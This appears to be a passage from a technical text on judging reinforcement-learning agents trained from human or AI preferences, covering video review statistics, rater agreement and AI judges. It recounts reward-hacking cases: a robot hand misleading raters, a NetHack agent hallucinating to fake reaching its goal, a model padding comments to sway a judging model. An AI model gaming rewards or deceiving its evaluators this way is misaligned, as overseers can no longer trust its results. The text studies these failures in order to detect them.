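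The test would be less clear if training had used many camera positions, since the agent could have learned a separate pose for each. Researchers would then need to try an unfamiliar change, such as adding a mirror that showed raters the gap. They could also look inside the policy network for information about what the rater can see, alter that information, and check whether the hand moved. OpenAI reported no test of this kind, so there is evidence that the hand misled its raters but none that the agent had a model of them.

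A new camera would fix the problem for longer if the agent has only learned a rewarded position. The camera would expose that exploit, and the agent would need more training to find another. An agent with a model of what raters can see could adapt to the new camera immediately.

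## Judging a behaviour from video

A label given during training can be wrong without doing much harm, because later labels may correct it. A mistake in judging a finished policy matters more, because that judgement decides whether anyone keeps the agent. The question also changes from which of two clips is better to how often the agent does what its designer intended. A fair viewing test requires choosing which episodes to film, how to show them, what to ask and whom to ask, roughly in that order.

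### Which episodes to film

The safest way to judge a behaviour from video is to watch a random sample of episodes (complete attempts at the task) recorded after training has stopped. The team fixes the number of episodes and their starting conditions in advance, then shows viewers every episode. A hand-picked video shows that the agent can do a backflip, but not how often it does one. Pairs of clips selected for labelling during training are also unsuitable if the software chose them because the reward networks disagreed about them.

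Suppose viewers watch $n$ random episodes and see no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that still fits this result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If viewers watch 60 episodes without seeing a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 4.9 per cent, so the agent could still fail about one time in 20. A single failure among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7 per cent. Viewers would have to watch 299 episodes without seeing a failure to lower it to 1 per cent.

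Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench*, a benchmark for AI models that detect robot failures, that people typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real-world trials, too few to distinguish them with statistical confidence. Even if a policy succeeds in all 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Extra episodes are easy to produce in a simulator, so the number people can judge depends on how much time they have to watch.

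The calculation covers only the conditions in the sample. Changes of background confused the Enduro agent that learned to drive level with traffic, and an overall sample of its driving might include very little fog. A team that cares about fog should film a random sample of foggy driving and report it separately.

### Clip length

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips improved the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time they took to answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range and settled on one to two seconds, with each answer taking three to five seconds.

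Short clips use a rater's time efficiently during training, but they can leave out too much. For example, raters seem to have found them confusing in Qbert, a game where the agent earns points by covering tiles. Ibarz and colleagues later found that a reward learned from people's labels in Qbert closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps, but did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps.

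To judge a finished policy, viewers need to see the whole event with a little time on either side. A backflip clip has to include the take-off and the landing. A video of a robot stacking cubes has to run until the robot has let go and the stack has stayed up. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an AI judge of robot video, lists recordings that end too soon among the cases where nobody can certify success or failure.

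Whole episodes take much longer to compare than short clips. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 12 people to each compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin, using an interface based on the one from 2017. They took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. Ibarz and colleagues allowed about five seconds per pair for their 1.7-second Atari clips.

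People also agree less about long videos. In *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate robot video, two people independently annotated each of 914 clips. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips of more than 80 seconds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Longer clips may also show harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop. For a long task, it is better to keep the whole episode and ask about each stage than to cut it into short clips, which would remove context. For example, people could be asked whether the robot picked up the cube and whether the cube stayed where the robot put it.

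### Playback speed

Viewers should watch each clip at normal speed first, because slow motion can make a jerky movement look smooth. They should then be able to replay it slowly, because people miss brief events. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) had two people compare 200 pairs of robot videos and checked their choices against a detailed score for each attempt. The choices sometimes conflicted with the scores because people had overlooked a short retry or a harmful event. None of the studies described here tested slow motion, so the recommendation to use it is based on the kinds of mistakes people made at normal speed.

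Slowing down a video doesn't add frames, so it can't show motion that happened between them. The can videos ran at 20 frames per second, while the simulated Hopper acts 125 times per second. At 20 frames per second, a Hopper video would show about one timestep in six, and a foot could touch the ground between two frames. The simulator can draw every timestep, so a team can record the full motion for slow replay.

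Software can also point viewers to moments worth replaying. Lyu and colleagues built an interface that marks key frames and highlights unusual features of each attempt, and tested it with 42 people who each labelled 105 pairs. People who used it labelled more consistently than people with an ordinary interface, but took longer. They also rated it better at helping them notice details. The software can highlight only what its designers thought to measure, so it may draw attention away from a problem nobody expected.

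### Cameras

Filming from at least two widely separated angles can reveal what a single view hides. The best-known example is the robot hand that hid the gap between itself and an object. Extra cameras are easy to add in a simulator, and the team should choose them before looking at the results. A camera that travels with the agent keeps its limbs large enough to see, while a fixed camera with lines drawn on the ground shows how far and how fast the agent moves. A camera on a robot's wrist is a poor choice as the only view. *RoboJev* reports that such cameras often lose sight of the object or its target.

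Some failures are hard to see even from a good angle. *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, gives as examples a peg that stops just short of full insertion and a gripper that looks closed but never touches the part. Viewers should have a close-up of the place where such a task succeeds or fails.

### Choices, scores and "can't tell"

If the designer wants to know how often a behaviour works, viewers judge episodes one at a time and answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If the designer wants to know which of two agents is better, viewers compare one episode from each.

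Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, but they published no measure of that consistency. They also tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from exact totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in Atari. This test used synthetic answers, so it shows what a network can learn from each kind of label but gives little evidence of how well people can provide them.

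Scores can be reliable if enough people give them. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people score each of 800 videos of robots handling objects. The reliability of the eight-person average was 0.951, where 1 would be perfect. A standard formula relates the reliability $R_k$ of an average over $k$ raters to the reliability $r$ of one rater:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

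The published reliability of 0.951 implies a reliability of about 0.71 for a single rater and about 0.88 for an average over three raters. These values are approximate because the published figure is an average over ten tasks. One person's scores therefore seem too noisy to separate two similar agents, but the average of three people's scores might be good enough.

Another weakness of comparisons is that the better of two clips can still be bad. *Video2World* (2026) compares coding agents that reconstruct a scene and a robot's behaviour from a video. Three raters judged each of 83 pairs, and could answer that A was better, B was better, the two were equivalent, both were poor, or they were unable to judge. Of the 249 answers, 68 were "both poor". If raters could only have chosen A or B, they would have had to pick a winner in those cases, and a reader might have assumed that the winner had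 succeeded.

The software put each video on a random side, shuffled the order of the questions and accepted a preference only after a rater had played at least 90 per cent of each playable video. Raters chose A 79 times and B 82 times, so there is no sign that they favoured one side.

All six "unable to judge" answers came from two pairs, with all three raters giving that answer for each. The programs behind all four videos had failed to build. A cluster of "unable to judge" answers can therefore reveal a technical fault, and someone should check for one before discarding the pairs.

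In training, the software drops pairs that a rater can't compare. Dropping unclear episodes from a final evaluation can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose that viewers of 60 episodes count 45 successes, 5 failures and 10 they can't judge. The success rate is 90 per cent without the unclear episodes. With them, it is 75 per cent if all ten were failures and 92 per cent if all were successes. A hand that blocks the view makes failures harder to judge, so the unclear episodes may well contain a higher share of failures than the rest. The team should show them again from another camera and report the full range for any that remain unclear.

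A verdict of "success" can also hide retries and harmful events such as collisions. In the *RoboGrade* collection of 2,301 recordings of real robots, 38.9 per cent of the successful attempts involved one or both. An AI model drafted the labels, and people reviewed about half of them. Viewers should give their overall verdict first, then answer separate questions about drops, collisions and retries.

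They also need a written definition of success, just as raters do during training. Navasardyan and colleagues compared their score with judgments from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robots' attempts. Some conflicts arose because an evaluator had counted lifting an object as success even though the robot later dropped it.

### Who should watch

The viewers should be people who did not train the agent and do not know which agent produced which clip. Someone who labelled the training clips may repeat the mistakes that the reward model learned from those labels. A designer knows what the agent is supposed to do and may judge a clumsy attempt generously. RoboArena does not tell its evaluators which of seven policies they are watching. *FailBench* describes the test as covering 600 episodes at seven institutions.

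New viewers need practice before their answers count. One participant in the can study at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. After seeing the robot push a can over and grab it, he gave this less weight, so his early and late answers followed different standards. A practice set that includes good, bad and odd attempts lets people settle on a standard beforehand. Participants also said that labelling many pairs would tire them, which is a reason to keep sessions short. Repeating a few pairs later, with left and right swapped, would show whether a viewer's answers have drifted.

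At least two people should judge each clip independently, so that the team can measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure behind the *RoboGaze* figures, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each choose the left clip half the time, they agree by chance in 50 per cent of pairs. An observed agreement of 80 per cent then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The two people in the *RoboGrade* comparison agreed on 88 per cent of pairs, which would give a kappa of about 0.76 on the same assumption.

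Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every episode gets the same verdict. If two viewers each call 90 per cent of episodes successes, they would agree by chance on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 82 per cent would give a kappa of zero.

### How often raters are wrong

Agreement between raters also gives a rough estimate of how often they make mistakes. If two raters make mistakes independently, each with probability $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 88 per cent corresponds to an error rate of about 6 per cent.

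The reward model usually includes a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random. Since a random choice between two clips is right half the time, this allows for 5 per cent wrong answers. Ibarz and colleagues found in 2018 that between 5 and 10 per cent of contractors' Atari labels were wrong, which is at or above that rate.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much labelling mistakes matter by adding them to synthetic labels at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10 per cent had little effect in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. One likely reason is that few clips from that game contain any reward, so most pairs should be ties. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 pairs show a real difference and raters get 10 per cent of all pairs wrong. They would label 45 of the 50 correctly, but if every mistake on a tie produced a preference, they would also record 95 false preferences,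 about twice as many as the true ones.

A majority vote removes many independent mistakes. If three people each misjudge 10 per cent of clips independently, at least two of them are wrong on only 2.8 per cent. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that everyone makes for the same reason. Viewers who all see the same hand in front of the same object could all make the same wrong judgement.

### How many comparisons

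Suppose viewers compare two agents, and the better one truly wins a share $q$ of the comparisons. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True preference for the better agent | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
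| 80% | 20 |

These numbers include only answers that state a preference. In *Video2World*, 65 per cent of answers did, and at that rate a team would need to collect about 300 answers to get 194 with a preference. At 26 seconds each, all 300 would take just over two hours.

The formula also assumes the answers are independent. Each comparison should use a new pair of random episodes, because 194 answers about one pair of videos would show only which of those two videos people prefer. Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other. If each person gives 20 answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 2.9 times as many comparisons as the formula gives (1 + 19 × 0.1). Asking more people for fewer answers each is better because it reduces this multiplier.

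### Ranking videos while a language model writes the reward

In the methods described so far, a network learns the reward from people's choices. *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the network with a language model that writes the reward as code. The method relies on people judging videos of agents that have finished training.

The language model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, then writes six different reward functions. The software trains an agent on each one and films it. A person picks the best and the worst of the six videos. The model receives the code behind both, and figures showing how each part of the reward changed during training, then writes six new functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons, with nine per round to find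 the best and worst of six videos and four at the end.

Yu, Tan and colleagues first tested their method with synthetic choices on nine simulated tasks. With 49 comparisons, it scored higher than older preference methods with 15,000 on seven tasks and tied with them on the two easiest. These figures overstate the performance of all the methods, because each is the best result from five experiments. They overstate the new method's performance most, because it also picks its best result from 30 candidate rewards within each experiment. *ICPL*, the version published in the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), acknowledges this and adds average scores, which also favour the method.

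A more informative comparison is with the same language model writing the same number of reward functions without feedback. Across five tasks, synthetic choices improved the best score by an average of 27 per cent, and real people's choices by about 18 per cent. More than half of the gain from people's choices came from one task, flying a quadcopter, where the improvement was 55 per cent. For a running humanoid and one of two robot hands, it was about 1 per cent, far less than the variation between experiments. The human trials used GPT-4o, and language models have improved a great deal since. A newer model might write better first drafts, leaving less for people's rankings to add.

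### The humanoid jump

Yu and colleagues also tried a task with no benchmark score, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". In the most common result, the robot lifted one leg, pushed off with the other and lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This jump would have passed a test of whether the robot got off the ground.

The volunteer in the published example rejected this jump in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, though it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. The volunteer had rewarded a promising start. In 2018, the same approach had trapped Atari agents in fruitless loops. It may have worked better here because each round trained new agents on newly written rewards.

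Twenty other volunteers then watched a video of this robot and one from the method without feedback, in random order. Seventeen preferred the robot trained with feedback. The comparison was fair to the method without feedback, since a volunteer had picked its video from five experiments with 36 candidates each. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 tries. At 95 per cent confidence, between 62 and 97 per cent of similar people would prefer the same video.

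All 20 people watched the same two videos, however, so the vote measures how widely people share a preference between those two. It doesn't measure how often the method produces a good jump, or even how often this robot jumps well. Testing that would require showing viewers randomly chosen jumps from several agents trained with feedback and several trained without it.

The published code also leaves it unclear what the model learned from the volunteer. In every round, the reward had the same four parts: upward movement, little sideways drift, low forces on the feet, and leg joints that on average stayed near their neutral position. The rounds differed mainly in how sharply each part counted. Nothing in the code explicitly rewards jumping from both legs, so another agent trained on the same reward might go back to lifting one leg.

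### A choice checked against hidden scores

The simulator scored the running humanoid, but the volunteers never saw the scores. Yu and colleagues describe one volunteer's choices in detail, so readers can see where that person's judgment went wrong. The scores in the first round were as follows.

| Video | Hidden score | What the volunteer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
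| 1 | 2.744 | Slower |
| 2 | 4.520 | Fastest, chosen as best |
| 3 | 0.192 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
| 4 | 2.517 | Slower |
| 5 | 5.937 | Slower than video 2 |

The volunteer had in effect sorted the videos into groups, which ordered 12 of 13 pairs correctly. In the one mistake, between the top two, the volunteer chose a robot that scored 24 per cent less than the best one available. The volunteer had judged speed by how quickly a robot left the picture, but the two robots were running in slightly different directions. A camera that followed each robot over a marked floor would have made their speeds easier to compare.

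The mistake didn't ruin the experiment. The volunteer's choices in the next four rounds scored 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983. The volunteer again missed a slightly better robot in the fourth round, choosing the one that scored 6.363 when one that scored 6.813 was available. People seem able to reject bad behaviour reliably from video but still have trouble choosing between two good attempts. Their judgements are often good enough to guide training, but they are a weak basis for saying which of two finished agents is better.

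### Tasks that people could not judge

Yu and colleagues left one task out of the human trials because people could not tell from the video alone whether a four-legged robot was following random movement commands. A viewer can see the robot walk smoothly to the left without knowing that the command was to go straight ahead.

Two tasks with robot hands had a similar problem but remained usable. Each hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, shown beside it in the video. Volunteers found it hard to estimate how far the object was from the target at any moment, but a new target appeared whenever the hand reached the old one, so they could judge the hand by how often the target changed. Showing each command as an arrow might similarly make the walking task possible to judge, at least when the robot sets off in clearly the wrong direction.

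## Using AI models as the judges

One reason to use AI models as judges is that a language model reading the simulator's record can compare a four-legged robot's commanded speed with its actual speed, which people couldn't do from video. Another is that a model can supply labels at any hour, so training doesn't have to wait for people. In-Context Preference Learning had a language model write the rewards but left the ranking to people, whereas the systems described here use a model for the judging too.

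The training loop is much the same as with human judges. Software sends the model a written goal with two images, two videos or two tables of numbers, and the model picks the better one. The software then fits a reward network to the model's choices. Some systems skip that network and use the model's score as the agent's reward.

### A backflip judged from numbers

In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 driven joints, to do a backflip. They got the preferences from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model. They sent it only numbers because they thought models such as GPT-4o were too slow and expensive to use on video and missed fine detail.

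The prompt describes the task, the desired behaviour and the meaning of each number. For walking, the numbers give the commanded speed, the body's actual speed, rotation, height and tilt, and which feet are touching the ground. Each query contains five pairs of recorded movements. For each pair, the model answers which is better, that they are equal or that it can't compare them. The prompt also tells the model to adapt its criteria as training goes on, so that standing up can count for more early on and the quality of the gait later.

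The software trains nine reward networks on these answers, keeps the three that best predict answers it held back, and averages them. It assumes that 15 per cent of the answers are random, compared with 10 per cent for people in 2017. The agent then trains on

$$r = \beta\, r_p + r_E$$

where $r_p$ is the learned reward, $r_E$ is a reward written by hand, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. As the robot improves, the model labels its newest movements and the networks train again on recent labels only.

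The Go2 robot turned a full 360 degrees and landed on its feet. With the hand-written reward alone, it turned 49.0 degrees on average. With a reward from Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, it turned 52.8. The comparison is fair because all three agents first learned to jump, began some practice attempts in mid-air and trained with a lighter body than the one used in the test. However, the Go2 had much more help than the Hopper of 2017, which learned its backflip from labels without any hand-written reward.

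The success depended on how the networks were set up as well as on the judge. With the same language model as the judge, the robot turned only 39.6 degrees when the networks learned from movements sampled across the whole of training instead of recent ones. It turned 57.2 degrees when they rated each moment separately, without the preceding movements. The language model gave almost no benefit in either case.

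Jian and colleagues also asked for faster or slower steps, which anyone can count. The robot took 4.54 steps per second with a prompt for a fast rhythm and 1.67 with a prompt for a slow one, compared with 2.78 without preferences. A full training run cost about $3 in model fees.

These results measure the robot's movement, not how often a person would have given the same answers as the model. The record can include things that video doesn't show, such as a command or the force at a joint, if someone adds them. The researchers chose the numbers in the record by hand, and warn that too many can confuse the model while too few leave out necessary context.

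### Judging from pictures

Some goals are hard to express as numbers. A folded cloth, for example, has no joint angles, but its shape is easy to see. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, to compare single frames from an agent's practice. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal. A second query then gives it that description and asks which image meets the goal better. The software discards pairs that the model rates as equal.

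On six of seven simulated tasks (all but folding cloth), the agents did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the benchmark reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, probably because the benchmark reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The same models did worse on every task when Wang and colleagues asked for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison. In the drawer task, most of the scores were probably 0, so the reward network learned to output 0 everywhere and the agent had nothing to learn from. A comparison can still show which of two barely opened drawers is further open. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports better results from ratings than from comparisons, so the advantage of comparisons may depend on how researchers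 ask for scores and train on them.

The models gave more right answers than wrong ones on all seven tasks, but made more mistakes when the two images showed similar progress. People also have trouble choosing between two good attempts. A single frame doesn't show motion, so a judge can't tell from it whether an upside-down robot is turning forwards or backwards.

In the three tasks with a robot arm, the researchers made the arm transparent to focus the model on the object. This would have made the false grasp of 2017 much harder to learn, because the hand couldn't have hidden the gap between itself and the object. However, the video doesn't show the model how the arm moved the object, or whether it did so safely.

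### Models trained to score robot video

More recent judges process whole videos and have been trained on recordings of robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents one that takes an instruction and a video of an attempt, then scores the attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The robot receives that score directly as its reward at the end of the attempt.

Most robot recordings show successes, which teach a judge little about failure, so the researchers turned some of them into examples of failure in two ways. They paired videos with different instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

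They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts with scores that a person had confirmed. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. These figures probably understate every model's error. The person saw a proposed score and could only accept or reject it, and the researchers dropped every example with a rejected score, so unclear attempts were the most likely to be left out.

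The errors also varied widely between collections of recordings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was off by 0.37 points on one and 1.49 on another. Stronger general models have come out since, but a designer still couldn't tell from a good overall average how well a model judges a particular robot from a particular camera.

Lee and colleagues also used three judges to train a real robot arm. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials.

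| Source of the reward | Toy moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

A person was the best judge on both tasks, but the lead over RoboReward 8B is uncertain because there were so few trials. If the two rewards were equally good, a gap as large as that between 75 and 50 per cent would occur about one time in five.

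*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, with 27 judges run on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter out bad ones. Their moment-by-moment scores were less reliable because they followed elapsed time more closely than what the robot had achieved. For example, a score can keep rising even when the robot places a cube and then knocks it off the table.

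Some of these models are trained in a way that makes this error likely. *Large Reward Models* (2026) labels each frame's progress by its position in the recording, so a frame 70 per cent of the way through gets 0.7. This requires no human labelling and is roughly right for a smooth success. But a model can fit such labels by learning what late frames look like, and the labels contain no examples of progress being lost.

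None of the 27 judges signalled when the camera had missed the decisive moment, whereas a person who sees a hand covering an object can answer "can't tell". *RARM* (2026) partly addresses the related problem of false progress by matching each part of an attempt to a reference video and withholding the reward when the match is uncertain. The method needs a video of the task done properly, which doesn't exist for a behaviour nobody has demonstrated.

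### A high accuracy that hides one failure

A judge can pass the usual tests and still teach the wrong thing. Robometer, the video model whose rewards led a robot arm to open the wrong drawer more often, gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Luo and colleagues show that this figure is a weighted average:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1 - \lambda) A_N$$

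Here $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. $A_W$ is the judge's accuracy at telling successes from those failures, and $A_N$ is its accuracy at telling successes from all other failures. Before training, $\lambda$ was about 0.17 and $A_W$ was 0.54, which implies that $A_N$ was about 0.91. Robometer was very good at spotting attempts that achieved little, and these were so common that its overall accuracy was high even though it did little better than chance on wrong-drawer failures.

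The rising success rate also hid the problem. On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent, while wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. After training on the simulator's record of task completion instead, wrong-drawer openings were at 10.0 per cent.

An exploit only has to outscore the behaviour it replaces, so Luo and colleagues suggest sorting the untrained policy's attempts by outcome and comparing the average score for each outcome before training. This check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies. It requires someone to think of the bad outcome first, or notice it among the early attempts.

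### The agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon drawn in letters and symbols. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress. They fitted a reward network to the answers and froze it. Like Llama 2, the network received only the messages as input. The software reduced the reward each time a message recurred, so an agent gained little by repeatedly opening doors.

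An agent trained only on the learned reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself. It killed more monsters and lived longer, whereas the agent trained on the score rushed down into levels it was too weak to survive.

The researchers then tried a much harder task, finding a character called the Oracle who lives several levels down. The benchmark gives 50 points for reaching the Oracle and none for getting closer, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. When the researchers added the 50 points to the learned reward, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, according to the original paper. Dharna and colleagues, who also describe the case, give the figure as 40 per cent.

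But the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. While a character hallucinates, the game draws monsters as other, constantly changing creatures. The agent found another monster and tried to survive beside it without attacking. If the game happened to draw that monster as the Oracle in time, the benchmark recorded a success.

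Both judges, the benchmark's code and Llama 2, had too little information. The code checked whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle but ignored the dungeon level and the word "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen, so the agent needed only the right symbol in the right place. Llama 2 had compared messages from an earlier agent's games. Its input included neither the screen nor any of the new agent's attempts, and because the reward was frozen, it could not mark the trick down.

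The hallucination therefore caused an error in the benchmark's check, not in the language model's judgements. Training on the language model's preferences produced an agent that could survive long enough to reach the flaw in the check, which an agent trained only on the 50 points never found.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards which separately lead to acceptable behaviour lead to bad behaviour together. The name overstates the role of the combination, because the check was wrong from the start. The error could not show up while the agent was too weak to reach either the Oracle or the mold's effects. When the researchers stopped counting successes during hallucinations, the agent still did well, though it succeeded less often.

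When the researchers reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without much changing its meaning, the new agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. This result is more worrying for anyone who writes prompts, because a designer could not have known from the two wordings which one would lead to the trick.

### Letting the same model judge the result

A model whose preferences trained an agent can also judge that agent. It already has the written goal, and it can assess thousands of attempts for little money. A better reason to use it is that it may catch errors introduced during training. In *LAPP* and *RL-VLM-F*, the agent maximised the output of a network fitted to the model's answers, and that network makes mistakes of its own. For example, it might overrate a strange twist that no labelled pair contained. The original model has never compared that twist with anything, so its answer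 is new evidence and may expose the error.

This argument fails when the agent was trained directly on the model's score. It is also weak when the model kept labelling the agent's latest behaviour during training. Training has then already removed much of the behaviour that the model scores low, and what remains includes the mistakes it scores high.

The drawer experiments show how misleading the result can be. On Robometer's scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.137 for agents trained on Robometer's scores and by 0.062 for agents trained on the simulator's record of completion. A comparison based on these scores would have favoured the agents trained on Robometer, although they succeeded no more often than the others and opened the wrong drawer far more often.

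A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. RoboReward 8B comes from another team, but it would have been a poor check on Robometer, because training on its scores also raised wrong-drawer openings, by 11.6 points. A language model that reads which drawer moved, and by how many millimetres, would be a better check because it doesn't rely on the same pictures.

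The second judge should also see only the behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed impressive skills, and the second copied them into its labels even when the code was trivial. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling. An agent that can write text, or display it in the simulator, could influence a judge in the same way.

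People can measure how often the model judge is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that the model passes, $a$ the share of those passes that people confirm, and $b$ the share of its fails that people overturn. The success rate is then

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose the model passes 80 per cent of 2,000 attempts. People check 100 random passes and 100 random fails, confirm 85 of the passes and overturn 10 of the fails. The estimated success rate is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 70 per cent instead of the model's 80, with a margin of about 6 points either way.

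However, people who watched 200 random attempts without any model would also get a margin of about 6 points, so a mediocre model judge saves them almost no work. If people agreed with 97 per cent of both the model's passes and its fails, the margin would shrink to about 3 points. Without the model, they would need to watch several hundred more attempts to get the same margin. People should also watch their sample from better camera angles than the model had, or they may confirm its mistakes.

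## Checking what the video does not show and deciding what to keep

Even from good camera angles, video does not show forces, commands or anything that happens in situations nobody filmed. A simulator stores much of this information, and software can use the learned reward to score any situation. A team can check the stored data and the scores before deciding whether to keep an agent.

### Plotting the learned reward against an outcome

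To compare each learned reward with the game score, Ibarz and colleagues cut a trained agent's play into stretches of equal length and plotted each stretch as a dot, with the score on one axis and the learned reward on the other. If the learned reward is right, the dots lie on a rising straight line. The line's slope and height don't matter, because labels don't determine the reward's scale or zero point. They used stretches of 25 steps in one chart and 1,000 in another.

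In the racing game Enduro, the rewards learned from people and from synthetic labels both matched the game's own reward well. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the rewards learned from people did not, partly because the contractors had been teaching a different goal from the game's.

The long chart can hide a badly timed reward, such as one for approaching a key, but the short chart shows it. Both charts leave out anything the recorded agent didn't do. These agents had trained successfully, so their play included little of the behaviour a new agent might try.

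A strong correlation between the training reward and the true reward does not rule out exploitation either. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed hand-written rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Agents exploited some of the flaws even though the two rewards were strongly correlated across 30 attempts.

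The learned and true rewards can rise together across one policy's attempts even when training makes the behaviour worse, because training changes the policy. Suppose an old policy averages 10 on the learned reward and 8 on the true one, and a new policy averages 12 and 5. Within each policy, the smoother attempts may score higher on both rewards, so a chart of one reward against the other slopes upwards for each policy. But the new policy behaves worse on average, since its true reward is 5 rather than 8. A useful chart therefore includes attempts from several saved versions of the agent.

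The model's accuracy on labels can't replace the chart. In Enduro, the model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, because the synthetic rater expressed a preference even when two clips differed by one point. The learned reward still captured the crashes, which lost the agent many points, and the agent drove well.

A new behaviour has no benchmark score, but a team can usually measure part of it. For a backflip, the team could plot the learned reward against the number of upright landings. If the reward rises while upright landings become rarer, something is wrong. The chart would not show whether the flips are elegant, which is partly what the labels were for.

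### Reading the simulator's records

The simulator's records can be used to check many things that video does not show. For a grasp, they show whether the fingers touch the object, how hard they press and whether the object rises with the hand. The false grasp of 2017 should fail all three checks.

A strange number can also be a sign of a behaviour that nobody expected. Dharna and colleagues describe a project that searched for different ways a simulated humanoid could move and sorted them by the share of time each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought zero contact was impossible. When they removed the rule that ended an attempt after a fall, the humanoid dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, with both feet barely touching the ground.

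Watching is still necessary even when there are records. In another of their cases, researchers trained teams of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The reward rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched, they saw the agents run out of the area they controlled, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. A record of who was giving the orders would have exposed this, but only if someone had thought to keep one.

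The records are also only as reliable as the simulated physics. In a hide-and-seek experiment, agents learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The recorded forces would be correct by the simulator's rules, so to find the flaw the team would have to compare those rules with real physics. Other agents pushed ramps through the outer wall, which the team could catch with a simple check that every object is still inside.

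A measurement works best as a check if the agent isn't trained on it. If a team adds finger contact to the reward, the agent may learn to brush the object without holding it, and the team will need another test, such as whether the hand can lift the object and keep it up.

### Changing the scene

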